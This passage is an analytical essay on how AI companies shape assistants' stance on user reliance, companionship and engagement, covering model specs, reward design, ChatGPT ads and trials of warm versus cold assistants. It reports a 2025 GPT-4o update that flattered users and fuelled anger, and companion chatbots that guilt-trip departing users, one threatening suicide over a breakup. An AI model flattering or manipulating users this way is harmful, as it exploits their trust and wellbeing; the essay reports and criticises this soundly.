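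The removed material included whole sections on loving humanity and being curious. Thezvi objects that loving humanity "is not a 'style' to then retire", and he has a point. An assistant's kindness to a lonely person can be called a tone of voice or a moral commitment, and OpenAI's decision to leave it to individual taste depends on treating it as a tone of voice.

OpenAI acknowledges in CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* that its models do not yet behave entirely as the Spec describes. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how closely they follow it. In its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which includes new tests for emotional reliance, OpenAI reports that working with more than 170 mental health experts led to 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of its desired behaviour in conversations about distress. This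 large improvement by OpenAI's standard can't show that the standard is neutral, since a model trained to praise solitude could improve just as much by a standard that favoured solitude.

### Reliance and friendship in Claude's constitution

Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution mainly to explain the character and judgement it hopes Claude will have. The constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, but none concerns friendship or attachment. Claude is supposed to weigh those subjects case by case. Users can also change some of Claude's defaults, for instance by asking it to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, provided there are no signs of risk.

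Anthropic tells Claude not to flatter people and not to optimise for engagement or reliance. It accepts that people will rely on Claude for some things, and makes a good deal turn on whether they would endorse this "on reflection". Its example is programming. Somebody who only wants a working program can leave the code to Claude, while somebody who is trying to learn should get help with learning. Claude should also consider whether it can reasonably infer that a form of dependence is against the person's long-term interest. (Whether anybody can know what another person would endorse on reflection is a difficult question in its own right.)

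Claude may provide emotional support on the further condition that it also helps the person find other sources of support. No such condition requires Claude to help a user find other programmers, even though he may depend on Claude's code for his living. So Anthropic must think that emotional support differs from programming in some way that matters, and that people are generally better off getting emotional support from several places.

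A fairly neutral reason for wanting users to have other sources of support is that a company can change or withdraw its product. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT in February 2026, and anyone who confided only in that model lost it on a date they hadn't chosen. Having other support protects users from this kind of loss, whatever one thinks of machines as friends. But a second assistant from a different company would protect them too. Anthropic would probably find that answer disappointing, and if so, it wants more for users than protection against losing a product.

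Anthropic also writes in the constitution that it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about us is engaging. People go back to such a friend because the friend does them good, not because they feel compelled to. This comparison helps rule out some tricks, such as ending every reply with a teaser. It is less useful for choosing among the four replies about the sister, because good friends would differ. One would ask what had happened between them, and another would consider it none of her business. A human friend also gets tired and has troubles of her own, which limits how much anyone can rely on her. Claude doesn't impose those limits in the same way, so a designer has to decide whether to imitate them.

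Anthropic recognises that it might impose a contested idea of what is good for people. In response, it says Claude can draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about being a positive presence in someone's life. Anthropic's summary of that wisdom is that flattery, manipulation, fostering isolation and enabling unhealthy patterns are corrosive, that paternalism and moralising are disrespectful, and that honesty, encouraging genuine connection and supporting a person's growth show real care.

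Most people in most places would probably agree with most of this, but the wisdom of humanity also includes a great deal that Anthropic leaves out. Hermits and some enclosed religious orders have treated withdrawal from ordinary company as a path to the best life. Many traditions put duty to one's parents well ahead of personal growth, and some have treated a wife's submission as a virtue. Anthropic had to choose among these ideas, and its choices look like those of a thoughtful modern liberal, perhaps one influenced by therapy. They may well be the right choices, but crediting them to "humanity" makes it harder to see that Anthropic made them.

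Training involves more selection. Anthropic explains that when it trains Claude to handle sensitive conversations, it bases what counts as an "appropriate" answer on people's feedback about how Claude should act and on data it generates from its own thinking about Claude's ideal character. In-house experts advise on both. These are reasonable ways to train an assistant, but they bring in the opinions of particular people at one company.

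### What the two companies take for granted

| Question | Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Do ties between people deserve support? | Yes, under a root rule that users cannot lift | Yes, since encouraging genuine connection is a form of care |
| May a user treat the assistant as a companion? | Yes, but it should avoid contributing to isolation | Yes, but it should help the user find other support too |
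| Is reliance a problem? | Emotional reliance is something to avoid encouraging | It depends on what the user would endorse on reflection and on long-term interests |
| Is personal development good? | Yes, in the sense of becoming better able to understand, choose and act | Yes, since supporting growth is a form of care |

Both companies are suspicious of exclusive attachment to an assistant, though neither forbids users from feeling it. Neither ranks marriage above friendship or relatives above chosen companions, and neither specifies how many friends a person needs or how many hours of conversation with an assistant are too many.

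Anthropic goes further in acknowledging disagreement. It wants people of many traditions and worldviews to have reason to welcome Claude, and it wants Claude to be wary of reducing the differences between them. On contested political and moral questions, it compares Claude to a mediator or civil servant, who keeps personal opinions out of the work. It does not apply the same reticence to isolation, presumably because it regards the harm of isolation as settled, unlike the ethics of abortion.

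### Protections or a view of the good life?

A defender of both companies can argue that these rules are minimal protections, which rule out a few bad relationships with machines and leave people to work out the good ones. Users don't have to have friends, and they can talk to ChatGPT or Claude all evening. The rules restrict the assistant, and through it a company that has a financial reason to want people attached. A therapist may not encourage a patient to drop her friends and depend on him, and this norm doesn't seem to assume any particular theory of friendship. Even someone who prefers machines to people has reason to want such a rule, because she might change her mind and need somebody to go back to. On this reading, the rules protect a fair opportunity to direct one's own life, which is the value Patten bases neutrality on.

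This defence works well for the prohibitions. If the assistant disparaged the woman's sister or pretended to be hurt when she logged off, it would be exploiting her, which would be objectionable however she prefers to live.

This argument works less well for the instructions to do something positive. OpenAI wants the model to support people's connection to the wider world, and Anthropic wants Claude to help them find other support. These instructions do more than leave people's options open, and they only steer people away from relying on the assistant. An assistant will not tell a user who confides everything in her husband that it could add to what he gives her, although a wife with only one confidant also risks a serious loss. Nor will it offer itself as an addition to the life of a man who spends his evenings reading novels or praying. If isolation were the only concern, that concern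 would apply to all of these people. The difference in treatment makes sense only if a machine is a worse substitute for other human company than a husband, a book or God. That is a view of good relationships, though it is widely shared and may be true.

OpenAI's decision to put its rule at root level strengthens the case that the rule is substantive. If the rule only protected people from being drawn in without noticing, an informed adult should be able to waive it, as they can waive the guideline on swearing. A company could reply that the people most at risk are also the most likely to insist that they have thought it through. That reply is somewhat persuasive, especially for users in a mental health crisis, but it is paternalistic and fits poorly with OpenAI's preference for rules that users can override. Anthropic avoids this difficulty by leaving the matter to Claude's judgement, which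 makes Claude's behaviour harder to predict.

Public support might make the problem less pressing. OpenAI writes in *Collective alignment* (2025) that no single person or institution should define how an ideal AI should behave for everyone. It surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and found that they largely agreed with the Spec. However, it published those results in August 2025, two months before it added the section on real-world ties, so they can't count as approval of that section. Also, only OpenAI can write root rules. The company does not claim that its choices are without downsides. It writes in a March 2026 account of its approach that people need clearer expectations about how AI systems should behave and "what tradeoffs they embody".

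### Warmth without an inner life

Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, described one of these trade-offs in her essay *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* (June 2025). She separates whether an AI is conscious, which she doesn't think anyone can currently settle, from how conscious it seems to users, which designers have a good deal of control over. She wanted ChatGPT's default personality to be warm and helpful without trying to form emotional bonds with the user. It could answer "How are you?" with "I'm doing well", as people do in small talk. It should not have an invented past, romantic interests or a fear of death, since these would invite unhealthy dependence.

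This position rests partly on honesty, since a user who believed in an invented childhood would be forming an attachment on false grounds. But honesty can't fully justify it, just as it couldn't fully justify the reminder about the machine, because people often grow fond of characters they know are fictional. The rest of the justification has to come from Jang's worry about dependence. She also worries that patient, endlessly affirming systems may make it easier to withdraw from other people, whose company is messier and more demanding. Here she expresses a view of good relationships more explicitly than the Model Spec's discussion of defaults does, and she presents it as a concern about consequences that nobody yet understands.

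Other companies have set different rules. Google, in its public account of the Gemini app, asks that replies not make assumptions about a user's intent or judge the user's perspective. Followed strictly, this rule would favour the brief acknowledgement of the remark about the sister. The rule is about respecting users, though, and gives little guidance on whether the assistant should accept the role of confidant.

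Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants many more, perhaps fifteen. He thought AI could help meet that demand but would probably not replace in-person connections. This treats artificial friends as comparable to human ones, a comparison that OpenAI's sample reply resists. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal rules had permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations between chatbots and children. Meta confirmed that the rules were genuine and said it had removed those passages.

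xAI provides the sharpest contrast. In July 2025 it added companion characters to its Grok app, among them Ani, an animated young woman who becomes more affectionate as the user talks to her. Instructions for the character that leaked that summer told the model to play a girlfriend who is madly in love with the user, in a codependent relationship, and extremely jealous. OpenAI and Anthropic treat exclusivity as a warning sign, and here it was part of the product.

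xAI could nevertheless offer a more neutral justification for Ani than OpenAI can for its rule on real-world ties. It need only claim that adults chose the character and that it takes no view of whether they should have. That claim would pass the test of justification, but it covers less than it seems to, because choosing a girlfriend character is not the same as choosing a jealous one. A man who picked Ani for her looks, and mentions that he is having dinner with a friend, gets the jealousy by default.

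## What does training for approval or engagement assume?

Ani was jealous because somebody had written jealousy into her instructions. A company can also end up with a clingy assistant without writing such instructions, if it trains the model on a measurement that rises when people keep talking. This method might look more neutral, since users' reactions shape the default and the company only counts them.

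### What the model learns to increase

Engineers call the measurement a reward. It may be a rating out of ten, a point for each further message, or a point if the user comes back the next day. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains. In textbook notation, it looks for the version of the model with the largest value of

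J(θ) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here θ stands for the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. The rewards, in order of time, are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, until the company stops counting. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E means the average over all the conversations the model might have, and J is the resulting score.

The formula contains no view of friendship, but it can't be used until somebody decides what counts as a reward, how long to count it, and how much weight to give later rewards. These choices can change which style of reply scores higher, as an invented example shows. Style A ends every reply with a warm invitation to say more. Style B is also friendly but lets the conversation end. Users rate A at 8 out of 10 on the first evening and 4 a month later, when they feel they have spent too many evenings on it. They rate B at 6, then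 7. They also visit A more often.

| What the company rewards | Style A | Style B | Style selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating on the first evening | 8 | 6 | A |
| Rating a month later | 4 | 7 | B |
| Both ratings, counted equally | 12 | 13 | B |
| Both ratings, the later one at half weight | 10 | 9.5 | A |
| Visits during the month | 20 | 12 | A |

B gets the higher combined rating only if the later rating has more than two thirds of the weight of the first. If the company discounts the future by 1% a day, a rating after 30 days keeps about 74% of its weight and training selects B. At 2% a day, it keeps about 55% and training selects A. An engineer choosing between these rates would probably not see the choice as a judgement about how people should spend their evenings.

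The later rating isn't obviously the right one to use. A conversation that got somebody through a bad night may have been worth having even if she thinks little of it a month later. Continued exposure to the assistant's style may also have influenced her later opinion. A company that uses the later rating is therefore making a judgement, though a reasonable one, that her second thoughts are better evidence of what is good for her than the relief she felt at the time.

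An early rating is more convenient to collect because a score for a single reply is available at once. Most users will never answer a survey a month later, and by then so much else has happened to them that the company can hardly tell what the assistant contributed.

Averaging the ratings in the formula also involves a judgement. Suppose that 90% of users rate a very warm assistant 8 and the other 10% find it unbearable and rate it 1, while everybody rates a more reserved one 7. The warm assistant's average is 7.3, so training selects it. Stray and colleagues' test of equal approval would select the reserved one. A model that can tell the two groups apart may learn to treat each as it prefers, which reduces the conflict for everyone except new users.

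### The case for counting visits

Engagement, meaning how much and how often people use a product, has one clear advantage over ratings. Clicking a thumbs-up takes almost no effort, whereas people who spend an hour with an assistant give up other uses of that hour. People generally return to what they value, and a company can count their visits without asking why they came. It counts a widower who wants company the same way as a student who wants help with statistics. On this view, the company is like a grocer who restocks whatever sells without judging what customers should eat.

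The comparison with a grocer works as long as the company claims only to sell what people choose. Its default then passes the test of justification. If the company also treats visits as evidence that the assistant is good for people, it must assume that whatever people repeatedly choose is good for them. Philosophers and most religious traditions have long disputed that assumption.

Compulsion is the usual counterexample. Many smokers buy cigarettes for decades while wishing they could stop, and their purchase records look much like those of people who are glad to smoke. Regret is a milder version of the same problem. A user may stay up until two in the morning talking to an assistant, enjoy most of it, and wish the next day that she had gone to bed, but the company would record the conversation as very successful. Defenders can answer that people eventually abandon products they regret using,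 so a company that counts visits over a year instead of a week will catch the mistake. That seems right for many products, but it works least well for those that are hardest to give up.

Loneliness distorts the measure in another way. A person with few alternatives comes back often because he has few alternatives, and his visits say little about how good the conversation is. He also counts for more. If the company awards a point per message, getting a man who sends 100 messages a night to write 10% more is worth as much as doing the same with twenty people who send five each. And if the assistant helps him find company elsewhere, his messages fall off and the company records a failure. None of this requires anyone to want him lonely. (Whether heavy use actually makes people lonelier is a question for experiments, and the formula can't answer it.)

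### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of training on approval going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, tending to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. By OpenAI's account, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

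OpenAI published two explanations. In the earlier one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blames too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. According to the longer account of 2 May, the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial separately. One change was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable replies. It also says the model's memory of earlier chats can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

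Invented figures show how this could happen even if nobody changed the primary signal. Suppose that signal gives a candid reply 7 points and a flattering one 5, while users' clicks give them 5 and 9. The candid reply scores higher on the primary signal alone, but the flattering reply scores higher overall once the clicks count for more than half as much as the primary signal. OpenAI has not published the real weights, so outsiders can't check how much the clicks contributed, and the company called its findings an early assessment.

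Before launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users in an A/B test, where two groups get different versions and the company compares ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The results were good, and so were most of the automated evaluations. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and launched the update because the users who tried it liked it. Such tests, like training, can select for engagement. If a company releases whichever version people use most, it favours engagement even if it never rewarded engagement in training.

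The update was therefore a success by the standard of immediate approval, and OpenAI needed a different standard to call it a failure. The Model Spec's rule against sycophancy supplied one. Flattery is easy to object to on neutral grounds, because a user who asks whether her business plan is sound wants to know whether it is. But honesty doesn't explain the whole complaint. An assistant that encourages a man to act on his anger at his brother may say nothing false, and objecting to that requires some view of how people should handle a quarrel.

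OpenAI promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch, even when metrics look good, and to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, which means raising γ in the formula. A higher γ would favour style B in the example, and it probably makes for a better assistant. But OpenAI also observed that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, no single default can capture every preference, and averaging their satisfaction over a longer period doesn't change that.

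### Companions that discourage leaving

Companion apps, which offer a character to befriend or date, show what a product can do when it mostly sells time spent using it. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined 1,200 farewells across six of the most downloaded apps. They found that in roughly two out of five, the companion replied with a tactic that might keep the user there. Some companions appealed to guilt, some hinted at something the user would miss by leaving, and others wrote as if they were physically holding the user back.

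The researchers then tested such replies in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, though from a low baseline, since people who have just said goodbye normally write very little more. People stayed out of curiosity or anger at the pressure rather than enjoyment. The same tactics also made them feel more manipulated and more inclined to give up the app. So a company that rewarded messages sent in the next ten minutes would keep these replies, while one that rewarded subscriptions still running in a year might well drop them.

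Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, studied whole relationships rather than single farewells. They interviewed 16 people who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion and were between 18 and 25 at the time. The participants came from seven countries, and the interviews averaged 66 minutes. Thirteen participants also shared parts of their chat histories, in response to prompts about moments such as a bedtime conversation or a task done together, so the researchers could read what the companions had written.

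The companions coaxed users into continuing, claimed to need their care and pushed for a more intense relationship. Some started sexual exchanges that the user didn't want, or begged for love. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. Chen and Hiniker call such behaviour "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships to benefit the product at the user's expense. They also describe features that reward long use. In an app called Nika AI, for example, the companion writes a journal entry about its feelings once a conversation has passed fifty exchanges.

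Sixteen people are too few to show how common any of this is, especially as the researchers recruited partly by contacting people who had already posted about their companions online, and people with dull experiences post less. Transcripts also can't show why a companion behaved as it did. The company may have asked for clingy characters, produced them by training for engagement, or used a model trained on many melodramatic love stories. The remedy would differ in each case, though the effect on a user whose companion threatened suicide would be much the same.

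One can object to these farewells without taking a view on whether people should have artificial girlfriends. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, and a program that tells a user it will die if he logs off is manipulating him, whatever he thinks of human company. Regulators have likewise acted on dating apps without needing a view on how people should date. Match Group used messages like "someone likes you" to bring people back or sell them subscriptions, and Chen and Hiniker recount that it came under a permanent order from the US Federal Trade Commission restricting deceptive advertising and requiring simpler cancellation.

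Milder cases are harder to judge. A companion that replies "Already? I was enjoying this" when a user says goodbye puts a little pressure on the user, but human friends often say the same thing. A designer who wants to forbid that sentence has to explain why a machine shouldn't say it, and the explanation will soon involve the machine's lack of feelings, the company's interest in the next message, or a view about who the user ought to enjoy talking to.

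### "No other objectives"

In September 2025 OpenAI added a root-level section called "No other objectives" to the Model Spec. It allows the model to pursue only goals that follow from the Spec and from legitimate instructions. The model must not aim to earn revenue for OpenAI, sell upgrades, preserve itself or gather resources, and it must not set out to enforce law or morality on its own initiative.

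OpenAI gives the example of a user on the free plan who is thinking of upgrading. He has little money to spare and mostly wants quick coding hints and help with emails. The model should compare the plans and tell him that the free one may well be enough. Urging him to upgrade would break the rule, but the model may recommend a paid plan to someone whose needs clearly call for one.

The section lists revenue but doesn't mention time spent. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it more broadly as a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". It also explains that some commitments in the Spec cover the company's intentions in training as well as the model's conduct. This matters because training could select the version of a model that keeps users talking longest, even if the model has no goal of doing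 so.

"Non-beneficial", like Gabriel and colleagues' "unwarranted", leaves open what counts. Nearly everyone agrees that an assistant shouldn't waste people's time, but somebody has to decide whether the man who spends two hours writing about his bad week benefited from the second hour. If OpenAI judges by his satisfaction that night, it is relying on the first rating again. If it judges by whether he slept or rang a friend, it needs a view of what a good evening would have been.

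In March 2026 OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced teaser-style phrases, such as "You'll never believe…", which look like bids for another message. The announcement didn't explain where the habit came from. The model was released months after the rule about objectives, which suggests that such a rule doesn't by itself keep these phrases out.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

Advertising has since given OpenAI a stronger reason to want long conversations. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*, the company postponed advertising in December 2025 to focus on improving ChatGPT, then announced its advertising plan on 16 January 2026. The test began in the United States with adults on the free tier and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI called the early results encouraging in March,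 and in May it announced plans to extend the pilot to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

BestMediaInfo's *OpenAI tests ChatGPT ads with guardrails* reports that OpenAI chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and responses to ads. The company labels the ads and keeps them visually separate from the reply. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT for Free and Go users* adds that OpenAI doesn't show ads in conversations about health, mental health or politics, or to users it identifies as under 18.

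OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. This protects a user who asks which running shoes to buy. It gives her less protection against a default that keeps her talking, because a reply that no advertiser influenced can still be written to prompt another message, and another ad can appear next to that message. The commitment on time-on-site covers that case. The excluded topics also do not cover every conversation in which someone might be vulnerable. The man with the bad week is talking about work, and he may never use a word that marks the conversation as being about mental health.

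Advertising has clearly changed OpenAI's incentive. Without ads, OpenAI pays for the computing time to answer each message from a free user and earns nothing unless that user eventually subscribes. With ads, a message may bring in enough revenue to cover its cost. There seems to be no public evidence that the replies have changed as a result, and it would be unfair to assume that they have.

*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) gives some reason to expect companies to show restraint with ads. It models a repeated game in which the company decides at each query whether to attach an ad, and the user then stays or switches to an alternative, such as a competitor. Ads bring in money immediately but make the user less willing to return, while ad-free replies make later visits and a subscription more likely. The company does best by showing an ad only if the immediate revenue exceeds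 the future value of keeping that user ad-free, and if the user minds ads relatively little.

In this model, a company shows restraint only because it fears losing users, so the restraint protects people who might leave. Somebody who is attached to the assistant and has nobody else to talk to is unlikely to leave over an ad. A company that followed the model could therefore treat its most dependent users worst, even without having formed an opinion about them.

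Every way of paying for an assistant gives its maker an interest in how people use it. Subscriptions create a different incentive from ads. A flat-fee subscriber who writes a lot costs the company money, so the company would rather have subscribers who are attached enough to renew and too busy to write much. Anthropic carries no ads, so its revenue isn't directly tied to how many messages people send, but it still needs people to come back.

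### A product built to reduce use

If rewarding use favours one way of living, a company might instead discourage use, by subtracting a point for every message beyond the tenth or training the assistant to end conversations early. If this were the only goal, it would produce an assistant so unpleasant that nobody opened it. The company would therefore have to combine it with a measure of helpfulness, and would again have to choose how much weight to give each.

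Rewarding an assistant for finishing quickly works well for tasks with a natural end, such as filling in a tax form, and hardly anyone would object. A conversation someone has for company has no such end. Rewarding a quick finish there would assume that less contact with a machine is better, which is as much a view of good relationships as assuming that more is better. The reward would suit users with friends to go to, but it would deprive a bedridden woman of some of the only conversation available to her and interrupt a novelist who likes to argue about his characters until midnight.

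A limit that the user sets is different, because the reason for it is her own. OpenAI lets people on the free tier turn off ads in exchange for fewer daily messages, which also happens to reduce use. But they make this choice to avoid ads, so it doesn't show whether they think they talk to ChatGPT too much.

The company could also leave how much people use the assistant out of the reward, and score replies only on accuracy and on whether they did what the user asked. This is worth doing because it removes a constant push in one direction. But the score wouldn't cover how warmly to answer someone who hasn't asked for anything, so the people who write the example conversations would decide that.

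Modestly discouraging use may still be justified on other grounds. A company that profits from longer conversations has a conflict of interest, and people often correct for such conflicts with rules that lean the other way, as when a judge withdraws from a case involving her cousin even though she might have been fair. One can defend such a rule without thinking that machines are poor company. But the defence depends on how much the incentive actually distorts the assistant's default behaviour, and a company that discouraged use more than was needed to correct that distortion would be acting on a view about how much people ought to talk to machines.

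## What do warmer defaults do to the people who use them?

Researchers can test how an assistant's manner affects people by randomly assigning users a warm or a cooler version, then comparing the groups some weeks later. Because assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups is probably due to the assistant's manner rather than to which users prefer a warm assistant. Three trials from 2025 followed people for three or four weeks.

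### Turning warmth up and down

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, with 3,534 adults in the UK, and reported it in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They varied what they call relationship-seeking, which covers more than warmth. A relationship-seeking assistant makes jokes, expresses feelings, claims experiences it can't have had, and tells the user more about itself over time.

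The simplest way to make an assistant warmer is to write an instruction telling it to be warm, but a user can often undo that by asking for something else. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector instead. A language model processes text in successive layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers. A steering vector is one more list, v, which a researcher adds to the numbers at a chosen layer while the model is running:

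h′ = h + λv

Here h is what the model would have computed on its own, h′ is what replaces it, and λ sets the size and direction of the change. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. A positive λ makes it more relationship-seeking, and a negative λ makes it colder and more formal.

To find v, the researchers collected thousands of pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking reply and one relationship-avoiding reply. They adjusted v until adding it made the first kind more probable and the second kind less, and subtracting it did the reverse. They then applied v to Meta's Llama-3.1-70B at five doses from −1 to +1. In a preliminary study, 297 people noticed the difference between doses and found the replies about equally coherent at each dose.

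Steering is hard to override. When simulated users told a strongly steered model to change its manner, its relationship-seeking score moved by less than 0.25 on a ten-point scale, while the scores of models given only written instructions moved by about four points. This makes the experiment clean, but it isn't quite a test of a default, because users can change a default by asking. The people who most dislike a chummy assistant would normally tell it to stop, which wouldn't have worked in this trial.

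In the main study, 2,028 people signed up to talk to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also decided at random whether each person discussed personal and emotional matters or debated UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions about a month later.

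The table compares the two relationship-seeking doses with the two relationship-avoiding ones in the four-week study.

| Outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the assistant was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the assistant | +10.3 |
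| Reliance (wanting to discuss problems between sessions, acting on what it said) | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the assistant as a friend and not a tool | +14.5 |

A warmer manner increases attachment modestly, but on average people in every group still saw the assistant as more of a tool than a friend. Most of these effects peaked at a dose of 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. Whether the assistant remembered earlier conversations made surprisingly little difference. Even when it remembered nothing, people had a stronger impression that the relationship-seeking versions remembered them.

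The setting λ = 0 is Llama as Meta trained it, not a neutral manner. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the median model from 2025 behaved like Llama with a dose of 0.28. If they had started from a different company's model, the manner at λ = 0 would have been different. The table compares warm versions with cold ones, so some of each difference may come from the coldness.

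### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking an experience from wanting to repeat it. The two usually go together, but a gambler may feel driven to play long after the games stop giving him much pleasure. Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild version of this gap between wanting and liking. They measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the assistant after each session, and wanting mainly by how sad people were, each week, that the conversations had finished.

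People's preference for the relationship-seeking versions shrank over the month. In the first session, people found them about 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap was about 4 points, partly because the warm versions had lost some appeal and partly because people had come to like the cold ones more than they had at first. A company that trains on first impressions will therefore overestimate how much people value warmth. But the warm versions were still ahead at the end of the month, unlike style A in the invented example of evening conversations. If both trends had continued at the same rate, the two would have been equally engaging after about a dozen more sessions, but nobody knows whether the trends would have continued.

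Sadness at the end of the week rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and rose faster with warmer versions. Most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose the assistant for good. It is hard to tell how much of the increase came from growing attachment and how much from the ordinary sadness of something ending.

The researchers also wanted evidence that didn't rely on people describing their own feelings. After the last task, they told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them finish immediately or spend unpaid time saying goodbye. Forty-four percent said goodbye. The odds of doing so were about twice as high as among people who had used the assistant only once, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies. Goodbye rates for warm and cold versions did not differ significantly on average, partly because a fair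 number of people said goodbye to the coldest one. About 16% of the people who did so felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2–3.5% for the other versions, so coldness has drawbacks too.

Kirk and colleagues sorted people by whether their liking and their wanting had risen or fallen. Both had risen for 45%. For 23%, wanting had risen while liking had fallen, which they call "decoupled dependency". A relationship-seeking assistant put roughly 4 more people in every 100 into this group than a relationship-avoiding one. A relationship-seeking assistant discussing emotional topics put about 9 more in every 100 there than a cold one discussing politics. The main sorting used only the direction of each trend, so someone who liked the assistant very slightly less and missed it very slightly more counted as showing signs of dependency. For that reason, the comparison between groups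 is more informative than the 23%.

### Well-being after a month

Before and after the four weeks, participants answered standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness, general well-being and contact with other people. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health, and expressed differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores vary. Compared with the relationship-avoiding versions, the relationship-seeking versions changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10).

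Kirk and colleagues stress the lack of a benefit, and conclude that such assistants imitate human relationships without providing their usual benefits. The same figures are equally strong evidence against the fear that a warm manner harms people's mental health. If a month of it had made users noticeably lonelier or more depressed on average, a trial of this size would very likely have detected the change. The result is less reassuring for anyone who talks to an assistant for hours, since participants typically talked to it for no more than ten minutes per session. It also can't show how either manner compares with having no assistant.

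Warmth improved people's mood. Right after a conversation, users of the relationship-seeking versions felt about 2.5 points better on a 100-point scale than users of the relationship-avoiding ones, but this advantage shrank over the month.

The topic of conversation also had a small effect on emotional health. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who debated policy. Compared with people who had only one session, the policy group had improved and the emotional group had barely changed. This suggests that talking about feelings mostly failed to help, rather than doing direct harm, although that comparison was not randomised. People who have to discuss their problems every weekday may also notice them more.

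### Assigned manner and heavy use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a 28-day trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Some typed, some spoke to a voice instructed to be formal and composed, and some spoke to a voice instructed to be spirited and captivating. The researchers also assigned each person personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. The analysis covers the 981 people who completed the study, out of 2,539 who enrolled, so it probably leaves out people who found the daily task tedious.

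The March 2025 version reported small differences between the groups. Users of either voice were slightly less lonely than people who typed, by 0.03 or 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4, and less emotionally dependent, by 0.07 to 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 5. But these figures adjust for how long each person used ChatGPT, and the assistant's manner had affected how long they used it. People with the captivating voice used it for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 minutes for those who typed. If a charming voice persuades mildly lonely people to stay longer, then comparing people who spent equal time with each version means comparing different kinds of people, which random assignment was meant to prevent. In a revised version from October 2025, the researchers reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

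More attention went to the finding that people who chose to spend longer with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent and less sociable, even after accounting for their scores at the start. For each additional standard deviation of daily use, loneliness was 0.03 points higher, emotional dependence 0.10 points higher, and socialising 0.05 points lower on a scale from 0 to 5.

The researchers didn't assign these people to heavy use, so the figures don't show that it caused anything. Someone whose marriage breaks up in the second week may talk to ChatGPT more and see friends less, and he would count as a heavy user who became lonelier. Adjusting for his starting score doesn't solve this, because the breakup came later. Even "heavy" use was limited, with the highest average under 28 minutes a day.

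Fang and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could become more distant as someone uses it more, and encourage that person to spend time with others. This could help if heavy use causes loneliness, but if loneliness causes heavy use, the assistant would be withdrawing from people because they are lonely. The March analysis also gave some reason to worry about distance. Among people who talked for longer, those with the formal voice socialised less and reported more problematic use than those who typed. This evidence is weak given the revised result, but it doesn't support the idea that a colder assistant is safer.

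### Evidence of benefit

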